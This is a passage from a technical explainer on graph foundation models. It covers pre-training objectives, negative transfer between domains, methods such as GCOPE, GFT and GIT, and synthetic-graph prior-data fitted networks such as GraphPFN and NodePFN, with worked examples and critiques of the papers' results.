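where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Suppose that the product of the two vectors is 2 for the true pair and −1 for the false one. The encoder then gives the pairs probabilities of 0.88 and 0.27, and the loss is 0.44. If the two products were the other way round, it would be 3.44.

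Contrastive learning works with altered copies. The developer makes two views of each node or graph, for example by deleting some edges in one and hiding some features in the other. The encoder should give both views similar vectors and give views of different things different vectors. A common loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}} = -\log \frac{\exp\big(\text{sim}(\mathbf{z}_i, \mathbf{z}_i')/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j} \exp\big(\text{sim}(\mathbf{z}_i, \mathbf{z}_j')/\tau\big)},$$

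where $\mathbf{z}_i$ and $\mathbf{z}_i'$ are the vectors of the two views, $\text{sim}$ is usually the cosine of the angle between them, and the temperature $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss separates close matches from distant ones. If an account's first view has a similarity of 0.9 to its own second view and 0.3 and 0.1 to the second views of two other accounts, the loss at $\tau = 0.5$ is 0.41. An encoder that could not tell the three apart would score 1.10.

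Feature reconstruction hides the features of a set $M$ of nodes and measures the error of the network's guesses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{feat}} = \frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{i \in M} \|\hat{\mathbf{x}}_i - \mathbf{x}_i\|^2.$$

A small graph might have three nodes with values 1, 3 and 5, with edges from the first to the other two. If the developer hides the 1 and the network predicts it by averaging the neighbours' values, the prediction is 4 and the squared error is 9. Training would move the network towards a better rule than plain averaging.

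### How pre-training can do harm

Each objective assumes something about graphs. Edge prediction gives linked nodes similar vectors. In Cora, where linked papers mostly share a topic, this also gives papers of the same class similar vectors. In a graph where fraudsters deal mainly with honest accounts, it makes the fraudsters harder to distinguish from honest users. Contrastive learning assumes that the alterations preserve meaning. Removing one of a paper's thirty citations doesn't change its topic, but removing a bond from a ring in a molecule produces a different molecule. Feature reconstruction assumes that a node's features can be partly predicted from its surroundings, and the rule that works for predicting them may differ from one graph to the next.

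The same structure can also mean different things. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GFT*, give the example of a triangle, which indicates a stable set of relationships in a social network but an unstable arrangement in a molecule. They measure negative transfer as

$$\mathcal{R}(S, T) - \mathcal{R}(\emptyset, T),$$

the error on target task $T$ after pre-training on $S$, minus the error without pre-training. A positive value means harm.

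Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *All in One and One for All*, looked for this effect on ten public graphs, five homophilous and five heterophilous. They pre-trained on nine graphs, then fine-tuned on the tenth with one labelled node per class. They tested two architectures with two contrastive methods, GraphCL, which creates views by altering the graph, and SimGRACE, which alters the encoder's weights. Simple joint pre-training gave lower accuracy than training the same architecture from scratch in 21 of 40 comparisons. With GraphCL, the accuracy of a graph convolutional network fell from 43.6 to 31.4 per cent on CiteSeer, a citation network, but rose from 58.1 to 73.5 per cent on Texas. Results with one label per class vary a lot between runs, so the smaller differences mean little.

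Pre-training on more source domains does not reliably help. *Text-Free Multi-domain Graph Pre-training* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2024) tested an older contrastive method, DGI, on Cora and on Photo, a network of products. One-shot accuracy often fell as the number of source domains grew.

### Combining domains in one encoder

GCOPE, the method that Zhao, Chen and colleagues propose, joins the separate graphs into one. It adds a virtual node, or "coordinator", for each graph, links it to every node in that graph, and links the coordinators to each other. For two graphs, the joint adjacency matrix is

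$$\tilde{\mathbf{A}} = \begin{pmatrix} \mathbf{A}_1 & \mathbf{0} & \mathbf{1} & \mathbf{0} \\ \mathbf{0} & \mathbf{A}_2 & \mathbf{0} & \mathbf{1} \\ \mathbf{1}^\top & \mathbf{0} & 1 & 1 \\ \mathbf{0} & \mathbf{1}^\top & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

where the last two rows and columns belong to the coordinators. Their feature vectors are parameters that the network learns along with its weights. GCOPE then trains with a contrastive loss plus feature reconstruction.

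In the same 40 comparisons, GCOPE did worse than training from scratch in only six. Removing the edges between coordinators lowered accuracy on all ten graphs, by 4.2 points on average. Zhao, Chen and colleagues attribute the benefit to information flowing between graphs, but this can only be part of the explanation. A paper in Cora is three edges away from a page in Texas, through both coordinators, and GCOPE's networks have two layers. The page's vector can therefore depend on the learned features of Cora's coordinator, but not on the features of any paper in Cora. Some of the gain may come from the coordinators' learned features, or from training batches that mix nodes from several graphs.

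GCOPE's accuracy also depends on the balance between its two losses. On CiteSeer, a weight of 0.2 on the reconstruction loss worked best, and large enough weights reduced accuracy below that of a network trained from scratch.

MDGPT, from Yu, Fang and colleagues, keeps the graphs apart and adjusts their features. It first compresses each feature matrix to a common width with SVD. It then multiplies every row by a learned vector for that domain, the domain token $\mathbf{t}_S$:

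$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{t}_S \odot \tilde{\mathbf{x}},$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. The encoder and the tokens train together on a form of edge prediction that ranks a true neighbour above several non-neighbours.

A token can shrink a component almost to zero or flip its sign, which could correct the arbitrary signs that SVD produces, but it cannot mix components. If the first component measures biology against astronomy in one graph and overall account activity in another, no token can turn one into the other. Saying that tokens unify the meaning of features is therefore too strong, although rescaling may still reduce conflicts. A new domain has no token, so a user has to learn a prompt for it during adaptation.

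*SAMGPT* (2025) argues that aligning features overlooks differences in structure. It adds structure tokens, learned vectors that adjust how the encoder combines neighbours in each domain. For example, the tokens could let the encoder smooth more strongly in a citation network than in a heterophilous web graph.

As Li and colleagues describe it, MDGFM uses domain tokens for the features and also changes the edges. It builds a refined version of each graph, balancing the nodes' features against their existing neighbourhoods, and a contrastive loss then matches the original graph with the refined one. This may remove misleading links, but a refinement that favours similar nodes could also remove the unusual links that reveal a fraudster.

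These methods try to make the domains more alike or to compensate for their differences. *Towards Text-free Graph Foundation Models* (2025) instead introduces MDGCL, whose contrastive loss trains the encoder to recognise differences between domains. During fine-tuning, an attention mechanism sets how much the model draws on each source domain. A network that can recognise a graph's domain can treat a triangle differently in a molecule and in a social network, but this ability is less useful on a graph unlike any of its sources.

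AnyGraph divides the work among several networks, called experts. Li and colleagues explain that it uses edge prediction to decide which experts suit a graph. This works for a new graph without labels because every graph supplies its own edges. Assigning very different graphs to different experts means they don't have to share weights, but each expert learns from less data. Also, the expert that best predicts a graph's edges may not be the best at separating its classes.

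### GFT and its codebook of trees

GFT, by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, uses the computation tree as a unit that different graphs might share. A node's computation tree writes out the steps of message passing for that node. If node 1 has edges to nodes 2 and 3, the two-step tree of node 2 has node 2 at the root, node 1 below it, and nodes 2 and 3 below node 1. A node can appear more than once because messages can travel back along an edge.

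Many earlier methods used subgraphs as their units, but a standard GNN cannot detect all of a subgraph's structure, such as whether it contains two triangles or one ring of six nodes. Trees lose the same information, but a GNN can process everything they contain. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues replaced the trees in GFT with subgraphs, average accuracy fell from 78.1 to 76.1 per cent and training took about a third longer.

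Pre-training has three steps:

1. A GNN turns each tree into a vector $\mathbf{z}$.
2. GFT replaces $\mathbf{z}$ with the nearest of 128 learned vectors, or tokens, which form its codebook.
3. Small decoder networks try to reconstruct the tree from the token alone.

With tokens $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, a tree with vector $(0.8, 0.3)$ becomes $(1, 0)$. The idea is that squeezing many trees through a few tokens preserves what recurs and discards incidental detail. Two terms in the loss keep the vectors and tokens close to each other:

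$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{code}} = \|\text{sg}[\mathbf{z}] - \mathbf{c}\|^2 + \beta\, \|\mathbf{z} - \text{sg}[\mathbf{c}]\|^2.$$

Here $\mathbf{c}$ is the chosen token, and $\text{sg}$ marks a quantity that training treats as fixed. The first term therefore moves the token towards the tree's vector, and the second moves the vector towards the token. Another penalty pushes the tokens apart so that they do not all represent the same thing.

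The reconstruction combines versions of all three standard objectives. GFT is trained to use the token to recover the root node's features, predict which nodes share an edge, and match the vector that a slowly updated copy of the encoder produces for the original tree. During fine-tuning, the codebook stays fixed while the encoder and classifiers continue to be updated.

GFT averaged 79.9 per cent over eight datasets, compared with 66.5 without pre-training. Most of this difference comes from FB15K237, a knowledge graph on which the version without pre-training scored 3.5 per cent and the full model 89.7. On the other seven datasets, pre-training added three points on average. The version without pre-training probably did so badly on FB15K237 because its frozen codebook contains only random starting values. If so, the comparison is weak evidence of what other graphs contribute.

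A better test varies the pre-training graphs. GFT's average was 79.3 per cent after pre-training on the target dataset alone, 79.4 on all the others, and 79.9 on all the datasets together. GFT therefore seems to avoid negative transfer, but adding the other datasets raised the average by less than a percentage point.

### GIT and task trees

Largely the same team then built GIT, described in *Learning Generalities Across Graphs via Task-Trees* (2024). A task tree has a virtual node at the top, linked to the nodes that matter for the task: one for a node task, two for an edge task, and all of them for a graph task. Each of these nodes has its computation tree below it. GIT averages the vectors of these trees, so node, edge and graph examples all have the same form. One for All also uses an extra node for this purpose, but GIT pre-trains without labels.

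For each task tree, GIT makes two damaged copies by hiding edges and features, and each copy's vector has to predict the other's. Writing the two vectors, scaled to length 1, as $\hat{\mathbf{z}}$ and $\tilde{\mathbf{z}}$, and a small predictor network with scaled output as $g$, the main loss is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\|g(\hat{\mathbf{z}}) - \text{sg}[\tilde{\mathbf{z}}]\|^2 + \|g(\tilde{\mathbf{z}}) - \text{sg}[\hat{\mathbf{z}}]\|^2\big).$$

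It resembles contrastive learning without the negative examples. A second term pulls every vector towards the average of its batch, to stop the domains from settling in separate regions. MDGCL, by contrast, trains its encoder to distinguish between domains.

The GIT paper compares pre-training on the target graph with pre-training on a mixed collection of graphs, with fine-tuning in both cases. On academic networks, GraphMAE, a feature-reconstruction method, scored 1.8 points lower with the mixed collection and One for All scored 2.9 points lower, while GIT scored 0.3 points higher. However, because GIT uses averaging, it can give two different pairs of nodes the same vector, as a plain GNN can.

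### What the theorems prove

The first theorem in the GFT paper concerns two nodes $u$ and $v$ with similar trees. It bounds the distance $\Delta$ between their vectors by the difference in their own features and the distances $\Delta_j$ between the subtrees below them:

$$\Delta \leq C_1 \|\mathbf{x}_u - \mathbf{x}_v\| + C_2 \sum_j \Delta_j.$$

The proof assumes that features and weights are bounded and that small changes to a layer's input cause only limited changes to its output. It also pads the trees with dummy nodes to give them the same shape. The result shows stability, although Wang, Zhang and colleagues call it "transferability". It also holds for an untrained network and does not involve labels. If a triangle means one thing in a social network and another in a molecule, giving the two similar vectors hinders transfer.

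A second theorem concerns the codebook. It treats the assignment of trees to tokens as a classification problem in which every tree has a true but unknown cluster. Its bound on the error includes the term

$$\frac{20\, C\, p(p-1)}{\rho \sqrt{n}},$$

with $p$ tokens, $n$ trees, a constant $C$ and a margin $\rho$ between clusters. GFT has 128 tokens, and its datasets contain about 22 million nodes, each the root of one tree. With $C/\rho = 1$, the term is about 69, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. The theorem therefore supports general advice, such as keeping tokens well apart, but does not guarantee that GFT's own codebook generalises.

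The GIT paper goes further and relates pre-training to performance on later tasks. For two encoders $\phi$ and $\phi'$, it states that

$$\mathcal{R}(\phi) - \mathcal{R}(\phi') \leq C \big(\mathcal{L}(\phi) - \mathcal{L}(\phi')\big)^{1/2},$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ is the lowest error that a linear classifier can reach on the new task and $\mathcal{L}$ is the lowest reconstruction loss in pre-training. If $\phi$ has a loss 0.04 higher than $\phi'$, its error on the new task should be at most $0.2\,C$ higher. This limits the damage from a worse pre-training loss, but does not show that a better loss brings a gain.

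The experiments are much better evidence for GIT than this theorem is. The proof assumes two classes and linear prediction layers. It also uses the same matrix of averages for the damaged pre-training trees and for the trees of the new task, in effect assuming that the two populations are alike, which is in doubt when a model moves between domains. The loss is also flawed because it compares an encoder's output with its own output on an undamaged tree, so a useless encoder that gave every tree the same vector would achieve a perfect loss of zero.

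### What the collections contain

The collections are small by the standards of language modelling. The ten graphs in the GCOPE experiments have about 55,000 nodes in total. GFT uses nine datasets of the same kinds as those in One for All. About 844,000 molecules supply roughly 99 per cent of their 22 million nodes, so a tree picked at random will nearly always start from an atom unless the sampling corrects for this.

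GIT pre-trains on six datasets: the Arxiv citation network, a network of Amazon products, two knowledge graphs and two collections of molecules. Yu and colleagues use 33 datasets in their benchmark and pre-train on a subset that also includes financial, protein and time-stamped graphs. These graphs vary widely in size. Texas has fewer than 200 nodes, while Elliptic, a financial graph, has 203,769. Li and colleagues warn that a model shared across domains can become biased towards the dominant ones.

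These collections often include the test graphs, without their labels. GFT's main results come from a model pre-trained on all the datasets, including the targets. This setup is legitimate for a user who can pre-train again for each new graph. For someone who downloads a finished model, the relevant results are those on graphs the model has never seen, which the GIT paper reports separately.

### Pre-training with labels

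GraphFM uses supervised pre-training. Li and colleagues report that its shared core learned to classify nodes on all of its more than 100 datasets.

Labels give the core direct evidence of which information is useful for classification. A self-supervised encoder may use much of its capacity for details that help to predict edges or features but are irrelevant to the classes. But GraphFM can learn only from labelled graphs, and what it learns may suit classification better than other tasks. Conflicts between domains also remain, because classes may depend on similarities between neighbours in one graph and on differences between them in another.

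### Choosing the pre-training graphs

Developers can use tokens and routing to try to limit the harm from unsuitable graphs, or they can leave those graphs out. The GIT paper compares pre-training on its mixed collection with pre-training on academic networks alone. With three labelled examples per class and no fine-tuning, the academic collection improved results on academic graphs by 1.1 points for GIT, 6.6 for GraphMAE and 9.0 for One for All. Part of this advantage may be because the academic collection included the target graphs.

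GIT's theory supports the same conclusion, although the paper uses it to argue for more diverse data. Another of its theorems bounds the error on a new task partly by the distance between the pre-training and target distributions. If the target consists entirely of molecules, a collection of similar molecules has a distance of zero, and replacing half of it with citation networks raises the distance. Diversity is useful when the target is unknown but can hurt when it is known. GIT compromises by pre-training on the mixed collection and then training further on one graph from the target's domain, with text descriptions of the classes as answers. This raised its average three-shot score from 57.8 to 60.2 per cent.

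Tree similarity offers a way to choose sources without target labels. Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained a model on one graph and fine-tuned it on another, using three airport networks and three networks of university web pages. For each of the six targets, the source with the more similar trees gave higher accuracy, by between 0.4 and 4.1 points. But each target had only two candidate sources, both from its own domain. The experiment also had no version without pre-training, so it cannot show whether either source helped.

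Another approach, by Cao and colleagues, is to test whether a statistical model of the pre-training graphs could have generated the target. Wang, Zhang and colleagues object that its assumptions rarely hold for real graphs from different domains. Developers still rely on judgement. GIT's developers, for example, chose the graphs for their extra training stage by hand. In a 2026 survey, Li and colleagues list how 23 models deal with differences between training and target graphs, and none of the listed strategies is to select the pre-training graphs. They conclude that expert models and routing only partly reduce negative transfer.

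## Pre-training on synthetic graphs

Developers who cannot find enough suitable real graphs can generate their own. A program can produce millions of labelled graphs, with settings that control how widely their structure, features and labels vary. The leading models trained this way are prior-data fitted networks (PFNs), which Müller and colleagues introduced in 2022 and which first succeeded on tabular data. In the comparison by Platonov and colleagues, only PFN-based graph models beat tuned GNNs, though they took longer to produce predictions.

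### Learning from generated datasets

Training a PFN repeats one short cycle:

1. Sample a data-generating process at random, such as a formula that links features to labels.
2. Generate a dataset from it.
3. Hide the labels of some examples. These become the queries, and the labelled examples become the context.
4. Train a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the hidden labels from the context and the queries' features.
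5. Start again with a new process, hundreds of thousands or millions of times.

Each synthetic dataset follows a different rule, so the network can lower its loss only by getting better at working out the rule from labelled examples. After training, a user supplies a real dataset and gets predictions by in-context learning, in a single forward pass.

Writing $D_L$ for the labelled examples, $x$ for a query's features, $y$ for its hidden label and $q_\theta$ for the network's predicted probabilities, the loss is

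$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{D \sim p(D)}\big[-\log q_\theta(y \mid x, D_L)\big].$$

To find the best possible network, fix one context and one query. Many different processes could have generated them, and these processes may give the query different labels. Let $p(y \mid x, D_L)$ be the frequency of label $y$ among all the synthetic datasets that contain this context and query. The average loss on this input is then

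$$-\sum_y p(y \mid x, D_L) \log q_\theta(y \mid x, D_L) = H(p) + \text{KL}(p \,\|\, q_\theta).$$

The entropy $H(p)$ does not depend on the network. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative and is zero only when $q_\theta = p$. The best network therefore outputs $p$ itself, which is the posterior predictive distribution:

$$p(y \mid x, D_L) = \int p(y \mid x, \phi)\, p(\phi \mid D_L)\, d\phi.$$

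Here $\phi$ is a data-generating process. The formula averages the predictions of all processes in the generator, weighting each by how often the generator samples it (the prior) and how well it fits the labelled examples.

For example, suppose a generator produces two kinds of graph equally often. In one kind, linked nodes share a label 90 per cent of the time, and in the other, 10 per cent. The context contains two edges, each joining nodes with the same label. The first kind of graph produces such a context with probability 0.81 and the second with probability 0.01, so the graph is of the first kind with probability 0.81/0.82, or 0.988. The chance that the next linked pair shares a label is $0.988 \times 0.9 + 0.012 \times 0.1$, or 0.89. A network that outputs 0.89 has an average loss of 0.35 on this input, compared with 0.69 for a network that always outputs 0.5 and 0.52 for an overconfident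 one that outputs 0.99.

*Learning Posterior Predictive Distributions for Node Classification from Synthetic Graph Priors* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that Müller and colleagues proved that a network with unlimited capacity that ignores the order of the examples converges to the exact posterior. A real network only approximates it. The posterior is also based on the graphs that the generator produces, so its accuracy on real graphs depends on how closely the generated graphs resemble them.

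### The attention pattern

In a transformer, examples exchange information through attention, which gives each example a weighted average of vectors from other examples. In a PFN the average covers only the set $C$ of labelled examples:

$$\mathbf{h}_i' = \sum_{j \in C} a_{ij} \mathbf{v}_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(\mathbf{q}_i^\top \mathbf{k}_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{l \in C} \exp(\mathbf{q}_i^\top \mathbf{k}_l / \sqrt{d})}.$$

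The vectors $\mathbf{q}$, $\mathbf{k}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ are learned transformations of each example's current representation, and $d$ is their length. The same rule applies whether or not example $i$ has a label. Labelled examples therefore influence one another and the queries, but queries don't influence any other example, so adding more queries doesn't change the predictions for existing ones.

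### TabPFN and LimiX

Hollmann and colleagues applied the method to tables in 2023 with TabPFN. Its training data come from random structural causal models, in which each variable is a function of its causes plus noise. To generate a table, the program builds a small random neural network, removes some connections, feeds in noise, and picks some neurons as features and another as the label. If one hidden neuron feeds both a feature and the label, the feature predicts the label without causing it, so using a causal generator does not by itself train a model to predict from causes.

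The first TabPFN represents each row as a single vector, or token, and needs a fixed maximum number of columns. Its successor TabPFNv2 and the similar LimiX instead use a grid with a token for each feature of each row, although LimiX groups features in pairs to reduce computation (Eremeev, Platonov and colleagues, *GraphPFN*, 2025). Each LimiX block has two attention layers that connect the features within a row and one that connects the rows within a feature. Only the attention across rows follows the PFN pattern. *Tabular foundation models for non-tabular tasks* (2026) notes that swapping two columns of a table leaves its content unchanged, and a grid of tokens suits this well because it needs no separate weights for each column.

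This design also suits node features, because a column of account balances and a column of word counts do not need a shared meaning.

The table models are still changing. *LimiX-2* (2026) criticises PFNs for predicting only labels. It trains its model, again on synthetic data alone, to fill in any hidden column, so every column supplies training examples.

### Turning a graph into a table

The quickest way to use these models on graphs is to write each node as a row. Eremeev, Bazhenov and colleagues (2025), in *Turning Tabular Foundation Models into Graph Foundation Models*, do this with a method called G2T-FM. To each node's own features they add:

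- the mean, maximum and minimum of each numerical feature over the node's neighbours, and the share of neighbours in each category for categorical features;
- the node's degree (its number of edges) and its PageRank, a score of how central it is in the whole graph;
- several eigenvectors of the graph Laplacian, a matrix built from the edges, which act as coordinates for the node's position;
- encodings called PEARL, which come from running a GNN on random node values several times and averaging the results.

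An unmodified table model then takes the labelled rows as context and the other rows as queries. The GNN that produces the PEARL encodings can keep random weights, so the whole procedure works without training.

For a graph of three nodes with features 1, 3 and 5, in which the first node is linked to the other two, most of the table looks like this:

| Node | Feature | Neighbour mean | Neighbour min | Neighbour max | Degree | PageRank | First eigenvector | Label |
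|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 0.49 | 0 | A |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.71 | B |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.26 | −0.71 | ? |

PageRank here uses the usual damping factor of 0.85. Node 3 matches node 2 in five of the seven columns, which favours label B. Node 3 is also closer to node 2 on the original feature alone, but the added columns separate both nodes from node 1 much more clearly. The eigenvector's sign is arbitrary, but this does little harm because the same choice of sign applies to a graph's labelled and unlabelled rows.

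TAG, described in *Bringing Graphs to the Table* (Hayler, Huang and colleagues, 2025), uses averages over one to four steps. For node 2, whose own feature is 3, these averages are 1, 4, 1 and 4. TAG also adds random-walk statistics, 20 Laplacian eigenvectors and the output of GPSE, a pre-trained network that describes graph structure. Hayler and colleagues describe their encoders as training-free, which is true for the user, although GPSE had to be trained beforehand.

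TAG's tables can have 90,000 labelled rows, 40,000 columns and 70 classes, while TabPFN accepts at most 10,000, 500 and 10. TAG therefore draws many smaller tables, each with all the unlabelled rows, a random selection of columns and a class-balanced selection of labelled rows. The table model makes predictions from each table, and TAG weights these predictions by testing combinations on held-out labelled nodes. TAG also includes eight least-squares predictors of the kind used in GraphAny. Like GraphAny, it needs labelled nodes on the target graph, although Hayler and colleagues call the result zero-shot.

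### What a row can leave out

No table model can recover information that its rows omit. Cagiano, Molfetta and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-to-Table Interfaces Control Relational Generalisation*, measure this loss as a ceiling on accuracy. If $n_{xy}$ of the $N$ queries have row $x$ and label $y$, the ceiling is

$$A^\star = \frac{1}{N} \sum_x \max_y n_{xy},$$

because identical rows must receive identical predictions. Without the original feature and the eigenvector, nodes 2 and 3 above have the same row. If their true labels differ, no model can classify more than two of the three nodes correctly.

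Table models can predict poorly even when their input rows distinguish every query. On CLUTRR, a set of puzzles about family relationships, Cagiano and colleagues gave table models labelled chains of two or three relations and tested them on chains of four to ten. Rows that recorded the position of every relation distinguished all the queries, and models using them fitted the short chains almost perfectly. But these models did worse on long chains than models using rows that only counted relations, because they had relied on the opening relations as a shortcut.

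They also ran TabPFN-3, a newer table model, on 57 knowledge graphs. Each row combined many graph statistics with ULTRA's score. TabPFN-3 ranked the candidate answers worse than ULTRA alone did on 48 of the 57 graphs. One likely reason is that the table model classifies each candidate separately, while the task is to rank the candidates against each other. These experiments concern relations between entities, so they do not show how often the same problems arise in node prediction.

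G2T-FM and TAG also leave out the labels of a node's neighbours. If nine of an account's ten contacts are known fraudsters, its row contains the ten contacts' average balance but not how many of them are fraudsters. The table model has all those labels in its context, but it can connect them to the account only indirectly, for example through similar eigenvector coordinates.

Other designs learn the conversion. Cagiano and colleagues describe GTAlign, which trains an explicit alignment between graph and table representations. The alignment could capture patterns that nobody thought to encode as a column, but it has to be learned from graphs. G2T-FM needs no such training and can switch to a better table model as soon as one appears.

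### GraphPFN's synthetic graphs

GraphPFN puts message passing inside the table model and trains it on synthetic graphs. Its generator first creates the edges and then the features and labels.

The edges come mainly from stochastic block models. These models divide nodes into groups, and the probability of an edge between two nodes depends on their groups, for example 5 per cent within a group and 0.1 per cent between groups. GraphPFN uses a version that also gives each node its own tendency to form edges. The expected number of edges between $u$ and $v$ is $\theta_u \theta_v\, \omega_{b(u)b(v)}$, where $\theta_u$ is the tendency of node $u$, $b(u)$ is its group and $\omega_{b(u)b(v)}$ is the rate for that pair of groups.

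Eremeev and colleagues found that the clusters in such graphs look too tidy, so they combine several graphs. The generator first makes a few separate block-model graphs, which form the first level. It then makes a second level, a single block-model graph with as many nodes as all of the first ones together, and matches the nodes of the two levels at random. The combined graph has an edge between two nodes if either level does. A person might belong to a group of colleagues at the first level and a sports club at the second, so the clusters overlap, as is common in real networks.

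Real graphs also have many nodes with few edges around a dense core. The generator adds these by preferential attachment, in which a new node links to an existing node $v$ with probability proportional to its degree:

$$P(v) = \frac{\deg(v)}{\sum_u \deg(u)}.$$

If a new node joins the three-node graph above with a single edge, it links to the first node with probability 1/2 and to each of the others with probability 1/4. GraphPFN's generator also draws the number of edges for each new node at random.

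The features and labels come from a random neural network, as in TabPFN, but some of its neurons use the graph. For each dataset, the generator picks a probability $p$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. With probability $p$, each hidden neuron combines values from a node's neighbours by one of five methods, such as the mean or the maximum. Otherwise it uses only the node's own values. The generator also feeds in the node's degree and PageRank, each with probability one half.

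The edges don't affect the labels when $p$ is 0 and neither structural input is present, while every hidden neuron depends on neighbours when $p$ is 1. GraphPFN is trained on the whole range, so it has to infer from the labelled nodes how much the edges matter.

### The model and its training

GraphPFN starts from the trained LimiX model and adds a graph adapter to the end of every block. The adapter is an attention layer in which each node attends only to its neighbours. It processes feature tokens separately, using the same edges for each, so the model can still accept any number of features.

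The adapters pass messages in both directions between labelled and unlabelled nodes, which gives neighbours' labels a direct route that the rows of G2T-FM and TAG lack. The rule that queries do not affect each other no longer holds, since one unlabelled node can influence the prediction for another through a path of edges. The argument about the posterior still holds if the whole graph, including the unlabelled nodes' features, is treated as known input.

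Eremeev and colleagues trained the adapters on 1.6 million synthetic datasets, which took about 36 hours on eight A100 graphics processors. They froze LimiX's own weights to preserve its handling of features. The training loss is cross-entropy for classification and squared error for regression, plus an edge-prediction loss with a weight of 0.1. Predicting the mean of the posterior predictive distribution minimizes squared error, so for regression the model learns a single best guess with no measure of uncertainty.

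### Which parts of GraphPFN matter

Eremeev and colleagues pre-trained several variants and tested them without fine-tuning on eight real datasets. Averaging their scores (average precision for classification and $R^2$ for regression, both multiplied by 100) gives:

| Version of GraphPFN | Average score |
|---|---|
| Standard | 62.5 |
| Edges placed completely at random | 57.7 |
| Preferential attachment only | 60.2 |
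| A single degree-corrected block model | 63.0 |
| No edge-prediction loss | 62.0 |
| Adapters that take a plain mean | 60.4 |
| Adapters in the style of a graph convolutional network | 60.8 |
| No random features at prediction time | 61.5 |

Realistic structure helps, since block models beat random edges by about five points. The extra realism in GraphPFN's generator did not improve results further, and the simpler block model scored higher on six of the eight datasets. Eremeev and colleagues report that GraphPFN's generator did better under an earlier version of their training procedure, and they kept it for consistency. Scores varied between pre-training runs, with standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.7 points, so the half-point gain from the edge-prediction loss is also weak evidence that the loss helps.

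GraphPFN adds eight random numbers to every node as extra features, which let it distinguish nodes that would otherwise look identical. Almost all the benefit of these random features comes from one dataset, twitch-views, where the task is to predict how many views a streamer gets. They raise the score there from 65.9 to 72.8.

The best evidence for synthetic pre-training comes from a fine-tuning comparison. Eremeev and colleagues fine-tuned both GraphPFN and a copy whose adapters started with random weights. The average was 65.6 with pre-trained adapters and 60.2 with random ones. The two models have the same architecture and LimiX weights, so the difference comes from the synthetic graphs.

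### NodePFN

Choi and colleagues developed NodePFN at the same time. They trained it from scratch on about 246,000 synthetic graphs, which took about six hours on one graphics processor. Half the graphs have edges placed at random. In the other half, a structural causal model generates the features and labels, and a block model then creates edges according to the labels.

Each layer adds the results of two branches to its input:

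$$\mathbf{H}' = \text{LayerNorm}\big(\mathbf{H} + \mathbf{H}_{\text{attention}} + \mathbf{H}_{\text{messages}}\big).$$

NodePFN has two branches, PFN attention and a graph convolution. Choi and colleagues argue that it converges to the posterior because both branches treat nodes the same regardless of their order. That condition is necessary but not sufficient. Like a standard GNN, NodePFN cannot distinguish two separate triangles from a ring of six nodes, so it cannot output a posterior that depends on the difference.

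It is also unclear how heterophilous the generated graphs are. Choi and colleagues sample a homophily level $h$ between 0.1 and 0.9. Their main text relates it to the edge probabilities within and between classes by $h = p_{\text{in}}/(p_{\text{in}} + p_{\text{out}})$, while their appendix gives $p_{\text{out}} = p_{\text{in}}(1 - h)$. With $h = 0.1$ and $p_{\text{in}} = 0.05$, the first formula makes $p_{\text{out}}$ 0.45 and the second 0.045. Under the second formula, the generator would produce graphs whose edges carry little information about the labels, but none in which nodes of different classes are more likely to link than nodes of the same class.

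In one ablation, Choi and colleagues removed the block-model graphs from NodePFN's training data. The edges in the remaining graphs were unrelated to the labels, so the model could not learn from them that linked nodes tend to share a label. Yet it still classified 80.6 per cent of Cora's test papers correctly, compared with 82.1 for the full version and 53.1 for TabPFN without the edges. Most of the gain on Cora therefore probably comes from the message passing and from preprocessing, which smooths the features along the edges before the model receives them. NodePFN's weights stay the same for every graph, but the number of smoothing rounds varies, from four for Cora to none for Texas or Wisconsin.

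Eremeev and colleagues tested NodePFN on eight datasets, and GraphPFN beat it on all of them. On artnet-exp, a network of artists, NodePFN scored 24.2 and GraphPFN scored 51.8. All eight datasets have more labelled nodes than the maximum of 1,024 that NodePFN's developers recommend, so the results are only weak evidence of how the two models compare on datasets with few labelled nodes.

### When the generator omits the target's kind of graph

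A PFN can only assign probability to possibilities that its generator produces. If the generator in the earlier example made only graphs in which linked nodes share a label 90 per cent of the time, the exact posterior would still give a probability of 0.9 that the next pair shares a label, even after a hundred pairs with different labels. A trained network might not even give 0.9, because such a context would hardly ever have appeared in its training.

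GraphPFN's generator does not cover graphs whose nodes are far apart, such as road networks. Eremeev and colleagues measured 10,000 of its graphs, and the average distance between two nodes never exceeded 9.6 steps in any graph. The average is about 130 in city-roads-M, a network of road segments. They acknowledge that their generator focuses on social and information networks, and suggest adding random graphs with a geographical layout.

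GraphPFN performed about as well as G2T-FM on city-roads-M, even though that graph's statistics lie outside the generator's range. GraphPFN's in-context score was 64.9, while G2T-FM scored 65.2 using the same table model, LimiX, without pre-training on graphs. On artnet-exp, whose statistics lie within the range, GraphPFN led by 51.8 to 48.4. One explanation is that the frozen table model still makes good use of the features when the adapters contribute little.

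### Limits on classes, context and memory

LimiX and TabPFNv2 handle at most ten classes, and NodePFN at most 20. GraphPFN and TAG use error-correcting output codes to handle more classes. For a graph with 21 classes, the method merges the classes into ten or fewer groups, predicts the group, and repeats this with different groupings. Each class belongs to a distinct combination of groups, so the predictions together identify it. This takes several runs, and an error in one can affect the final answer.

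Memory is a harder problem because GraphPFN processes the entire graph at once. City-reviews, a graph of reviewers, has 148,801 nodes, a tenth of them labelled in the tests by Eremeev and colleagues. Attention from every node to every labelled node involves about 2.2 billion pairs for each feature token, while the graph has only 1.2 million edges. Memory use also grows with the number of features. GraphPFN ran out of memory during fine-tuning on PubMed, which has fewer than 20,000 nodes but 500 features. On two other datasets, Eremeev and colleagues first compressed the features to 64 columns with PCA, which again risks discarding useful information.

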